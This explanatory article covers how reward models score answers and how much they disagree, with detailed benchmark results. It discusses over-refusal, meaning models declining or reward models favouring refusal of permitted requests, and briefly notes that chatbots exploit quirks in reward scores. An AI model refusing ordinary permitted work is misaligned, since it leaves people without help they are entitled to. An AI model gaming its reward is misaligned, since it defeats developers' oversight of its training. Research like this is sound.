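# Reward model disagreement on refusals and contested values, and what it shows about "helpful" and "harmless"

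## How reward models turn "helpful" and "harmless" into a score

A reward model gives a numerical score to an answer to a prompt. Developers train it to predict which answers people or other judges prefer, then use its scores to train a language model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some developers now have an AI system do part of the judging, but the rest of the procedure is much the same.

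Developers often describe the chatbot they want as "helpful" and "harmless". These goals enter a reward model through its training labels, since neither word appears in the mathematics. The labels depend on the person or system that compared the answers and the guidance they had. Two teams with the same two goals can therefore train reward models that rank the same pair of answers in opposite orders.

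### From a preference pair to a score

Suppose a user asks which household chemicals give off a dangerous gas when mixed. One answer names bleach and ammonia, explains why the fumes are toxic and tells the user to keep the two apart. The other is an apology and a refusal. A rater reads both and picks the better one. The two answers to the prompt, with the rater's choice marked, form a preference pair. A training set holds tens or hundreds of thousands of these pairs.

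To build the reward model, developers start from a base model, a pretrained language model that has learned only to continue text. They replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. Then they adjust the model until its numbers fit the raters' choices.

"Fit" has an exact meaning here, and it comes from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write m for the margin, the score of answer 1 minus the score of answer 2. Then

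P(a rater prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any margin, positive or negative, into a probability between 0 and 1. During training, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice, and training reduces the total penalty.

| Margin | Probability that a rater prefers answer 1 | Penalty if the rater chose answer 1 | Penalty if the rater chose answer 2 |
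|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

A confident mistake adds a large loss, as the last column shows, so training pushes a reward model toward small margins where it cannot predict the raters' choices. Inverting the formula gives the best margin as the natural logarithm of the odds that raters choose one answer over the other. If 73 raters in 100 would choose the answer about bleach, the best margin is about 1, and if they would split evenly, it is 0. A margin of 0 can therefore mean either that all the raters are undecided or that half are certain of one answer and half are certain of the other.

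The formula also uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no predictions, so a raw score of 4 from one reward model can't be compared with a 4 from another.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early and influential account of the method from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested how well margins match raters' choices by plotting the accuracy of their reward models against the size of the margin. With helpfulness data alone, the points lay very close to the logistic curve. With helpfulness and harmlessness data mixed together, the model was slightly underconfident, meaning it matched the raters a little more often than its margins implied.

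The raters are not involved in the next stage. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This happens many thousands of times. Developers usually subtract a penalty when the language model drifts too far from where it started, but otherwise training optimizes only the score, so the chatbot can pick up any quirk in the scoring.

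Bai and colleagues measured this directly by splitting their data in half and training one reward model on each half. They then trained language models against the first reward model and scored the results with the second. The two sets of scores stayed fairly close up to roughly 150,000 training samples. Beyond that point, the first reward model gave higher scores on average, so part of the language model's score was not reproduced by a second reward model with the same design and labels from the same pool of raters.

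### What Anthropic told its raters in 2022

In 2021, Anthropic researchers proposed "helpful, honest, and harmless" as a goal for AI assistants. A year later, Bai and colleagues turned "helpful" and "harmless" into training data. They wrote that their aim was "not to define or prescribe" what the words mean, and they mostly let their crowdworkers interpret them "as they see fit".

The researchers set up two tasks. In the helpfulness task, a crowdworker chatted with a model, asked for help with anything that could take the form of text, and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In the harmlessness task, the crowdworker tried to get the model to use toxic language or help with something like a bank robbery, and at each turn chose the *more harmful* reply, which the researchers then treated as the worse of the two. The first round of data collection produced about 44,000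 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

The harmlessness labels came largely from people who were trying to break the system. That approach works well for collecting flagrantly harmful requests but presumably yields few sincere, awkward ones, such as a worried parent's question about poisons.

The crowdworkers did get some guidance. Under the longer instructions for the *helpfulness* task, the assistant should never condone "obviously bad or illegal behavior" and should "politely refuse" a request for help with something highly inappropriate. The definition of helpfulness therefore already included some harmlessness, and raters had to interpret "obviously" and "highly" themselves. In a later message, the researchers suggested that the regular workers treat factual inaccuracy as harmful, "or just view confident inaccuracy as harmful", which are two different standards.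 The researchers also discussed difficult edge cases with this group on Slack, so raters had informal guidance that outsiders cannot now read.

Raters could mark how strongly they preferred a reply, and the instructions told them to choose a button near the middle if the two were about equally good or bad. The researchers then discarded every comparison at the weakest level of preference, so the reward model never trained on the pairs that raters found closest to a tie. The person who wrote the prompt normally labelled the pair too, so disagreement between raters would normally appear as inconsistent labels on similar prompts rather than conflicting labels on the same pair.

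The group was also small, with roughly 20 crowdworkers accounting for about 80% of the data at one stage. The researchers selected people for the quality and variety of their writing, without checking whether their labels matched anyone else's. When the researchers later compared labels on about 320 pairs, they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They called this poor, though they suspected the sample was unrepresentative.

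The labels did contain a real opposition between the two goals. A reward model that learned mainly from one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. A model trained mainly on helpfulness data tended to pick the more harmful reply, most likely because the more obliging reply to a request for help with a robbery is also the more harmful one. Mixing the two datasets largely fixed this, but somebody has to choose the proportions.

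### From crowdworkers to written constitutions

Next, *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, kept human labels for helpfulness but took the harmlessness labels from a language model that applied a short list of written principles. When the judge is a language model, its instructions are written down, so anyone can compare them with another text and easily find the differences.

*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes the instructions for one such judge. It had to answer yes or no to whether a single response was harmful, considering whether it was offensive or discriminatory, helped with a dangerous or illegal act, or gave sensitive or consequential advice "without modesty or care". A blunt but correct answer about a drug dose might count as harmful only because of the clause on modesty. Anthropic's crowdworkers had no such checklist and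 chose which of two replies was *more* harmful. For another dataset, the same paper's judge had to predict which of two answers Reddit readers would upvote, with a reminder that people also upvote what entertains them. A reward model trained on those choices would also learn preferences, but for what the judge expects Reddit readers to upvote.

Anthropic's present standard is much longer. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) takes dozens of pages to describe how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic calls the document a crucial part of its training process. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), a short Bloomberg news report, the document's role in training includes the ranking of responses, which produces preference pairs.

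For Askell and colleagues, a helpful answer takes account of what the person wants right now, the goal behind the request, the unspoken standards the answer should meet, the person's right to make their own decisions, and their long-term wellbeing. They distinguish this from obeying or pleasing the user. They list eight considerations for judging harm, including how likely and how severe it is, how many people it would reach, whether the information is already freely available, and whether the only person at risk has consented. They don't assign weights to these considerations. Seven prohibitions, such as the one on serious help with weapons capable of mass casualties, apply regardless of how these considerations are weighed.

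They also leave their ethical terms undefined. An ethical term used without further explanation means whatever it normally means in that context. This resembles the 2022 policy in that it still relies heavily on the ordinary meaning of the words, but the interpreter now has far more information, which will be enough for many requests.

OpenAI defines its terms in a public document, the Model Spec. The latest version dates from 29 October 2026 and, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The first roughly corresponds to "helpful" and the second to "harmless". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi found the new version similar in substance to the old one, and complained that many of the new examples have overdetermined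 answers, so they teach neither the model nor the reader what to do in a difficult case. If that is right, it is a serious gap for anyone who labels borderline pairs, since the easy pairs hardly need a specification.

OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that what counts as "helpful and safe" depends heavily on context and on value-laden decisions, and that greater intelligence alone will not tell a model which trade-offs to make. The company therefore combines hard rules that no user can override with defaults that users and developers can change, and revises both in public. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes one such revision, in which the company surveyed over 1,000 people around the world, found that they largely agreed with the Model Spec, and changed some of the parts they disagreed with.

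Both documents describe the behaviour a company intends, and OpenAI says the Spec is not a full account of its training. Outsiders cannot check how closely the labels used to train a given reward model follow the published text. The texts also change, so a company's reward models from 2025 and late 2026 may reflect different standards.

### Refusals and contested questions

A refusal is a response that declines all or part of a request. If a user asks how to whittle a knife so that he can kill his sister, Askell and colleagues want Claude to withhold the instructions, and few raters would object. The same request without the stated intent to kill is just a question about woodworking.

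Over-refusal is declining a request that the model should have answered, such as the question about household chemicals. Askell and colleagues imagine 1,000 different people sending that question. They conclude that it is probably fine to answer, because most of the senders are curious or careful, the information is easy to find, and knowing it prevents accidents. Lecturing the user is a milder failure. OpenAI gives the example of a request for a business plan for a tobacco company, where the model should write the plan without first asking the user to justify the business ethically. RewardBench, a public test of reward models, checks for over-refusal as well as dangerous compliance.

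If a user rewords the chemicals question as a request for detailed, step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases at home, Askell and colleagues want more hesitation, even though the user could find the information elsewhere. The refusal boundary is the range of requests for which it is unclear whether a model should answer, answer in part or decline, and it lies somewhere between these two wordings. It also depends on context. Askell and colleagues think a user who claims to be a nurse and asks about overdoses should normally get an answer, but probably not if the company running the service has warned that its users may be emotionally vulnerable. A reward model that receives the question without that warning still has to score the answers.

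A contested value question is a political or moral question on which informed people hold opposed views, such as whether abortion should be legal. These questions seldom involve danger. Askell and colleagues want Claude to discuss the arguments but keep its own opinion to itself by default. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI likewise keeps objectivity as a firm default, and that users may explicitly ask for a particular perspective but the model should not adopt one by guessing what they want to hear. These rules settle whether to take a side, but they give much less guidance on whether an answer is balanced or which of two balanced answers is better. The reward model must still produce a margin between the two.

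One would expect reward models to disagree about refusals and contested values. Measurement can show whether they do so more often than on comparable prompts of other kinds, but the pattern would be hard to interpret because at least four explanations could produce it. Chance differences in training, such as the random seed or the order of the data, may tip close calls one way in one reward model and the other way in the next. Reward models may also inherit different systematic leanings from their base models, which preference training fails to remove. The labelling instructions may conflict, so that reward models disagree even when each matches its own instructions. Or "helpful" and "harmless" may be underdetermined concepts, so that their meaning and all the relevant facts together do not settle whether they apply to a case.

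## What counts as disagreement, and as disagreement concentrated in one place

Researchers measure disagreement between reward models in at least four ways. Which prompts are most disputed can depend on the measure, so researchers need to choose a measure before making any claim about refusals or politics.

### Four measures

Take the question about household chemicals again, with one answer that explains the danger and one that refuses. Here are invented scores from three reward models:

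| Reward model | Score for the explanation | Score for the refusal | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 2.0 | 2.3 | −0.3 |

B and C prefer opposite answers, which is sign disagreement. The rate of sign disagreement is the share of preference pairs on which two reward models make opposite choices. Machine learning has a standard version of this measure, which *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) defines as the probability that two models with similar overall performance output different decisions for the same case. The measure ignores how strongly each model prefers its answer, so A and B count as agreeing, even though a language model trained against A would get a strong push toward explaining and one trained against B would get almost none.

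The difference between margins reflects that. It is 2.8 for A and B but only 0.5 for B and C. But a large difference doesn't mean that two reward models prefer opposite answers, and it can be interpreted only if a point means the same in both models.

Rank correlation measures how similarly two reward models order many answers to one prompt. Kendall's tau, a common version, is the share of answer pairs that the two models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, the share in opposite orders is (1 − tau)/2. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compares how reward models rank possible answers to the prompt "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" The average tau between two reward models was 0.55, or roughly 22% of answer pairs in opposite orders. Between reward models and people, it was 0.29,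 or roughly 35%.

A single correlation doesn't show where in the ranking two reward models disagree. Training mostly rewards the top answers, so disagreement there matters more than disagreement at the bottom. In *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), reward models picked the best of 16 answers. Two reward models whose base models differed only in their random seed picked different answers more than half the time, although their accuracy on ordinary test data was nearly identical.

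The last measure is the variance across an ensemble, meaning a group of reward models trained for the same job. One can take the variance of their scores, of their margins, or of the probabilities that their margins imply. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) uses the probabilities. Variance doesn't separate disagreement about strength from disagreement about direction. Margins of 2, 4 and 6 have a variance of 4 but all have the same sign, while margins of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have a variance of about 0.01 but split two to one on sign.

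Variance among reward models also misses errors that all of them share. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an ensemble whose members all gave a high score to a long reply that never answered the question. Gleave and Irving tested how well variance predicts error, using artificial labels whose correct probabilities they knew, and found a rank correlation of at most 0.36. They suspect that their reward models were too similar because all came from one base model. Low variance is therefore weak evidence that a case is settled.

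### Raw scores and rescaling

The number that one can add to a reward model's scores without changing its predictions can even be different for every prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues write this as

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and C(x) is any number that depends only on the prompt. Both versions fit the training labels equally well. One reward model might give every answer to a question about poisons five points more than another does, and nothing in its training would correct this. Comparing the two raw scores would then suggest a dispute about poisons where the two models rank every answer identically. Eisenstein and colleagues, who needed comparable scores, added a small penalty during training that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

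Anyone working with finished reward models can instead subtract one response's score from the other's, since C(x) cancels out of the margin. Margins are still hard to compare across models because their units can differ. If every reward model followed the Bradley–Terry formula and had well-calibrated probabilities, a margin of 1 would mean the same odds in all of them. But publicly released reward models come from many different training recipes, and some have larger margins throughout.

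The usual remedy is to rescale the scores. Min-max rescaling subtracts a reward model's lowest score in the whole pool of answers and divides by the difference between its highest and lowest, so that all scores run from 0 to 1. This never reverses a preference, but it can create or hide a difference in margins. Suppose two reward models both have a margin of 2 on some pair. The first has scores between −5 and 5, and the second has scores between −35 and 5 because it gave one garbled answer −35. The rescaled margins are 0.2 and 0.05, so the models now seem to differ on a pair where their margins were equal. The prompt constants also affect the rescaled margins, because the lowest and highest scores usually belong to different prompts. Dividing each margin by the typical size of that reward model's margins would keep the prompt constants out and reduce the effect of one odd answer.

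### The Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competition

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, searched for the largest disagreements between reward models. They drew 1,000 prompts from a pool and had five language models answer each one, giving ten answer pairs per prompt and 10,000 in all. Ten public reward models scored every answer, and the researchers applied min-max rescaling to the scores.

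Ten reward models form 45 pairings. For each pairing, the researchers calculated how far apart the two models' rescaled margins were on each answer pair and kept the ten answer pairs with the largest difference, for a total of 450. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, chose the better answer in each. A reward model won a point when it preferred the judge's choice and its opponent didn't. The researchers then applied the Bradley–Terry formula to these wins, this time with reward models as the competitors, to get an overall ranking.

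The paper gives scores for five of the selected cases. In the table below, a positive margin means that the reward model preferred the same answer as the judge.

| Prompt | Margin of one reward model | Margin of the other | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens if one lemming jumps off a cliff | 0.15 | −0.59 | 0.74 |
| A funny, inspiring poem for Women's Day | 0.19 | −0.43 | 0.62 |
| How to stop an aggressive cat | 0.07 | −0.53 | 0.60 |
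| A scenario for AI in healthcare | 0.29 | −0.54 | 0.83 |
| The light that hot metals give off | 0.67 | −0.10 | 0.77 |

All five are sign disagreements, though the method doesn't require that. In the cat case, nearly all of the difference comes from one reward model's strong preference, while the other is close to indifferent.

Agreement with the judge ranged from 24.9% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B to 91.6% for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. The lower figure is below chance, but it comes from pairs that the researchers chose because another reward model differed sharply from this one. When two reward models make opposite choices, exactly one matches the judge, so the average rate should be close to 50%. The ten published rates average 49.9%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B did far better on RewardBench 2, a fixed test.

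Luo and colleagues also gave 200 of the selected pairs to two more AI judges and to three language researchers, who decided by majority vote. The AI judges agreed with one another on about 95% of the pairs, and each matched the human majority on at least 92.5%. The majority vote doesn't show how often the researchers disagreed, but reward models clearly can disagree very strongly on pairs that other judges find fairly easy.

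The prompts came from tests of general knowledge, school mathematics, coding, common misconceptions, everyday common sense and general chat. None of these tests is dedicated to refusals, and the judge's seven criteria, which include accuracy, clarity and conciseness, don't mention harm. The competition therefore shows large disagreement well away from the refusal boundary, over matters such as how long an explanation should be or whether a poem should rhyme, but it cannot show whether disagreement is greater at the boundary.

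Adding refusal prompts to the pool would not be enough to fix this. The method keeps only the most extreme 450 of 450,000 combinations, and a sample chosen for disagreement can't show how common disagreement is. *JudgeProfile* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its human check of 23 answer pairs, 21 of which the researchers had picked because AI judges disagreed about them.

### Concentration and matched controls

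Disagreement is concentrated in one kind of prompt if its rate there is higher than on comparable prompts of other kinds. This comparison requires matched controls, which are ordinary pairs of answers that resemble the borderline pairs in whatever else could produce disagreement, such as answer length, the models that wrote the answers and, most importantly, how close the two answers are in quality. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes from earlier work that the predictions of equally accurate models vary most near the decision boundary. For a reward model, that boundary is a margin of 0 between the two answers' scores, so pairs close in quality are likely to produce more disagreement whatever their topic.

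In an invented example, two reward models show sign disagreement on 12% of ordinary pairs and 35% of borderline pairs, a difference of 23 percentage points. Many of the borderline pairs have small margins, and the models disagree on 30% of ordinary pairs with equally small margins. Comparing pairs with similar margins therefore reduces the apparent concentration to 5 points.

Those 5 points could easily be due to chance if the sample is small. With 200 independent pairs in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 14 points, which includes zero. With 1,000 in each group, it runs from about 1 to 9 points.

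The margins used for matching should come from a source other than the two reward models being compared, such as a panel of other reward models or several human votes on each pair, because the two models' own margins already determine whether they disagree. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) uses a simpler substitute, sorting a public preference dataset into three levels of difficulty by the difference between a language model's ratings of the two answers.

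Matching can also remove part of the effect being studied. If some margins are small because raters understand "harmless" differently, some of the 18 points that matching removed came from that difference. A careful study would report both figures, 23 points before matching and 5 after, and would check how the raters voted on the close pairs.

### Comparisons across kinds of prompt

No published study appears to compare rates of sign disagreement on borderline requests or contested value questions with rates on matched ordinary ones. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) come closest in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*. They attached ten separate scoring layers to one small base model, trained them all on the same preference data, and measured the variance across the ten on each section of RewardBench. Scores ran from 1 to 20.

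| RewardBench section | Median variance of the score for the better answer | Median variance of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Chat Hard | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

Disagreement is highest on safety when measured by raw scores, but highest on ordinary chat, with safety second, when measured by margins. Margins, which cancel the prompt constants, are the better measure, so this experiment gives little support to the idea that disagreement is concentrated on safety.

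The experiment doesn't refute the idea either. Banerjee and colleagues infer from the variance of the margins that the ten scoring layers can disagree in their preferences, but variance alone can't show that, because margins of 2 and 4 differ and still favour the same answer. An easy chat pair may well have large margins that vary a lot and never change sign, while a reasoning pair with tiny margins could change sign often. The sections also aren't matched controls, because they test different kinds of comparison. According to *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Chat compares a bad answer with a good one, Chat Hard a good answer with a great one, and Safety a refusal with compliance. Since all ten scoring layers shared a base model and a set of labels, the experiment also leaves out any disagreement that comes from different base models or labelling instructions.

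Published accuracy scores also limit how often two reward models can disagree. If they pick the officially better answer on shares a and b of the pairs, they must make opposite choices on at least |a − b| of the pairs and at most (1 − a) + (1 − b). *ReasonGRM* (2025) lists accuracies on Chat Hard of 91.4% for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and 66.7% for InternLM2-7B-Reward, so these two disagree on at least 24.7% of the pairs there. On Safety their accuracies are 92.0% and 88.3%, so they disagree on at most 19.7%. For these two models, sign disagreement must therefore be more common on the difficult chat pairs than on the safety pairs. Most of this difference comes from InternLM2's weakness on Chat Hard, and RewardBench's safety pairs have an official right answer, which the most contested requests would lack.

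Studies of AI judges, which compare or grade answers under written instructions, have mixed results. In *GIM* (2026), five judges agreed most on quantitative reasoning (kappa 0.868) and less on subjective constraints (0.682). Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. This fits the idea that judges disagree more on judgement calls, though the test wasn't about refusals. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports substantially higher agreement on violence and extremism than in some other harm categories. "Safety" is evidently too broad a category for locating disagreement, since it includes both clearly harmful requests and borderline ones.

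The missing comparison would take little work. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) describes 54 small reward models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with three random seeds, and tested on tasks already sorted into those two groups. Counting how often these models make opposite choices on pairs matched for closeness would give a first estimate for safety prompts in general, though someone would still have to pick out the borderline prompts.

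## How reward models score borderline requests and refusals

Public tests of reward models already include hundreds of preference pairs in which one answer refuses and the other complies. Almost all of these pairs have an official right answer. When that answer is plainly right and two reward models disagree, at least one of them has made a mistake. Truly borderline requests have no agreed label, so the people who build tests tend to leave them out.

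XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) consists mostly of clear cases. It has 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words and 200 unsafe ones. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) illustrates the contrast with a question about how to kill an enemy in a video game and one about how to make a bomb. A reward model that prefers a refusal to the video game question has most likely just learned to associate the word "kill" with refusals.

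### RewardBench and its three patterns

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the first widely used test of this kind. Its safety part has 740 pairs. The paper scored more than 80 models, but they are now more than two years old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

| Subset | Pairs | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
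|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 100 | Refusal | Dangerous answer from an uncensored model |
| Offensive requests | 100 | Refusal | Offensive answer from an uncensored model |
| XSTest, should refuse | 154 | Full or partial refusal | Compliance |
| XSTest, should respond | 250 | Compliance | Full or partial refusal |
| Do-Not-Answer | 136 | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |

The more cautious answer is correct in 490 of these pairs, so a reward model that always scored the more cautious answer higher would be right about 66% of the time. The researchers checked the pairs by hand. They admit that some XSTest prompts are tricky, such as a question about violence in a fictional story, and for those they kept the label XSTest's creators intended.

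Many of the models in the test are chat models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses preference pairs directly and needs no separate reward model. A DPO model can still be used to score an answer by comparing the answer's probability under that model with its probability under the model before DPO training.

Lambert and colleagues describe three scoring patterns. Some models score refusals higher when a request is harmful and answers higher when it is safe, some tend to score refusals higher for all requests, and some tend to score answers higher for all requests. The figures below are the percentages of pairs in which each model scored the official answer higher.

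| Model | Pattern | Dangerous | Offensive | XSTest, should refuse | XSTest, should respond | Do-Not-Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Separates the two | 93.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 87.2 | 79.4 |
| Starling-RM-34B | Separates the two | 84.0 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 93.6 | 61.8 |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | Leans toward refusal | 93.0 | 95.0 | 91.6 | 56.8 | 78.7 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | Leans toward refusal | 93.0 | 83.0 | 80.5 | 41.6 | 90.4 |
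| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | Leans toward compliance | 25.0 | 61.0 | 51.3 | 92.4 | 25.7 |
| Beaver cost model | Leans toward refusal | 99.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 35.2 | 76.5 |
| Beaver reward model | Leans toward compliance | 3.0 | 28.0 | 15.6 | 78.8 | 19.1 |

Two models' accuracies limit how often they can disagree. Starling-RM-34B and StableLM 2 scored 96.9% and 96.6% on RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs, so they make opposite choices on at most 6.5% of them. On the safe XSTest prompts, which sound alarming, they make opposite choices on at least 36.8%. The chat pairs aren't matched controls, though, since they compare a good answer with a bad one. Nearly everyone would answer the safe XSTest prompts, so the simplest explanation for the disagreement is that StableLM 2 gets many of them wrong.

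Reward models with the same overall safety score can differ widely on safe requests. Llama 3 70B Instruct, prompted to act as a judge, and Stable Code Instruct 3B, a small coding model, both have an overall safety score of 69.2%. On the safe XSTest prompts, Llama scored 97.2% and Stable Code scored 42.4%, so they disagree on at least 54.8% of those response pairs.

Much of the disagreement between reward models can come from their training labels. The same research group trained the two Beaver models, one to judge harm and the other to judge helpfulness, and they make opposite choices on at least 96% of the dangerous requests. Smaller changes to the data also affect scores. Two versions of the chat model Zephyr differ only in how their developers filtered one preference dataset, and they scored 74.3% and 61.0% on safety.

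Lambert and colleagues note that some developers run a separate safety filter alongside the chatbot, so a reward model may score low because it was never meant to judge harm. Scores also depend on the scoring method. When the researchers scored fourteen DPO models without comparing them to their starting models, safety scores fell by about 10 to 49 percentage points. Some of the apparent disagreement about refusals may therefore come from how researchers calculate a model's preferences.

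### The Do-Not-Answer scores

Several models that do well elsewhere score much lower on Do-Not-Answer. Starling-RM-34B, two other reward models and GPT-4 Turbo each scored 61.8% (84 of 136 pairs), although all four were right on at least 94% of XSTest's harmful prompts. Several other models came within a few pairs of the same Do-Not-Answer score.

This may be because of how Lambert and colleagues built the subset. In the other harmful subsets, the preferred answer is a full or partial refusal, which usually contains an apology or a plain statement that the model won't help. In Do-Not-Answer, the preferred answer only has to be harmless, so it may discuss the topic at some length. A reward model that has mainly learned to recognise refusals would therefore have much less evidence for identifying the preferred answer. The larger Qwen1.5 models, which lean toward caution in general, scored between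 84% and 90%. Models that don't lean toward caution can also score well. SOLAR-10.7B reached 84.6% on Do-Not-Answer while also getting 91.6% of the safe XSTest prompts right.

We can't tell from accuracy alone whether the models near 62% fail on the same pairs. Two reward models that each score 61.8% could disagree on none of the pairs or on as many as 76% of them. If the models fail on the same pairs, some of the official labels may be doubtful, or the models may share a weakness. They only have similar error rates if they fail on different pairs.

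### RM-Bench and RewardBench 2

Refusals are usually shorter than compliant answers, so a reward model that favors long answers will look permissive even if it has learned nothing about harm. RM-Bench helps separate the effect of length from the model's judgment of harm. Its safety part has 157 safe prompts and 284 harmful ones, and Liu and colleagues prepared every answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. They then compared each version of the better answer with each version of the worse one, for nine comparisons per prompt.

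Style strongly affected accuracy. Across the whole test, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model overall, was right 89.0% of the time when the better answer had the more elaborate style, but only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, when the worse answer did.

Safety was nevertheless the easiest part of the test. The twenty best models scored between 78.9% and 95.7% on it, compared with 51.4% to 71.4% on mathematics and 49.6% to 59.4% on code. Given their accuracies, the top two models can disagree on at most 11.2% of the safety comparisons. On mathematics they could disagree on up to 77.6%, though the true figure could be far lower. Liu and colleagues also examined one large reward model that scores correctness and length separately. Its correctness scores clearly separated good answers from bad ones only on safety, where one answer refused and the other contained harmful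 information.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by having reward models pick the best of four answers, so guessing is right only 25% of the time. The 21 leading models in its table scored 88.1% to 96.9% on the new safety section, which has 450 prompts, but 35.0% to 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". These scores are from 2025 and don't include reward models released this year.

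Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the best overall score and scored 96.7% on safety. An older Skywork model had the best safety score, 96.9%. Since the two models erred on 3.3% and 3.1% of the prompts, their choices can differ on at most 6.4%. Large chatbots acting as judges scored lower, with 88.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 89.5% for Claude Opus 4. These lower scores may not reflect the chatbots' judgement, because the companies' safety filters may have blocked some requests before the models could compare the answers.

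The high scores need a large caveat because Malik and colleagues left out several categories of request, including subjective matters and underspecified queries, to avoid questions on which users might disagree about the right behaviour. They also gave each prompt one noncompliant answer and three compliant ones, so a reward model that always preferred refusals would do very well on this part of the test, however it scored answers to the video game question.

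Even so, some of the remaining labels are open to dispute. One published example is a request for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the official answer is a refusal that mentions infection and scarring. Many people would think an adult who wants to tattoo himself should get the guide, with a warning about hygiene. Askell and colleagues, for instance, treat the consent of the only person at risk as a reason to answer. If most reward models prefer the refusal, they may have learned the same convention, so their agreement doesn't show that the case is settled.

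The training data still affects the scores on these clearer cases. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on two preference datasets and reported the best result for each. Safety accuracy was 86.7% with one dataset and 92.0% with the other. Their results with other base models show similar gaps.

### Removing neurons from small reward models

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* looks for the source of such differences inside the models. It compares small reward models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data, its harmlessness data, or both. These models contain neurons, small units that each produce a number, called an activation, for each piece of text. To remove the neurons that seemed most important for each goal, the researchers set to zero the 10% with the highest average activation on the relevant training data.

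The table gives average accuracy before and after the removal, in percent.

| Training data | Dangerous | Offensive | XSTest, should refuse | XSTest, should respond | Do-Not-Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 95.8 → 71.9 | 99.0 → 71.6 | 98.7 → 71.2 | 5.8 → 32.8 | 88.7 → 66.6 |
| Helpfulness only | 0.2 → 14.1 | 18.7 → 35.1 | 11.5 → 27.5 | 91.4 → 70.1 | 11.2 → 27.4 |
| Both | 41.6 → 37.8 | 87.0 → 53.6 | 86.1 → 52.4 | 63.9 → 61.0 | 31.2 → 37.0 |

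Before removal, reward models trained only on harmlessness data prefer the refusal for about 94% of the safe XSTest prompts. On the same prompts, they disagree with helpfulness-trained models at least 85.6% of the time on average. The preference for refusal seems to reflect a gap in Anthropic's harmlessness data more than a strict standard of harm, since that data presumably contains few innocent questions with alarming words.

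The helpfulness-trained and harmlessness-trained models also often disagree on prompts that have nothing to do with refusals. On AlpacaEval Hard, a set of ordinary chat pairs, the helpfulness-trained models were right 95.6% of the time and the harmlessness-trained models 15.9%, so they made opposite choices on at least 79.8% of the pairs. Conflicting labels can therefore cause widespread disagreement that isn't concentrated near the refusal boundary.

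The researchers conclude from the removals that each group of neurons promotes its own goal and suppresses the other. The same pattern could also appear if removing neurons simply damages a reward model. Its choices should then become more random, and its accuracy on pairs should move toward 50% from above or below, as it does in 14 of the 15 cells above. Damage would also explain why the models trained on both kinds of data improved on Do-Not-Answer, a result the researchers treat as an exception. Those models started at 31.2%, well below chance, so more random choices would raise their score.

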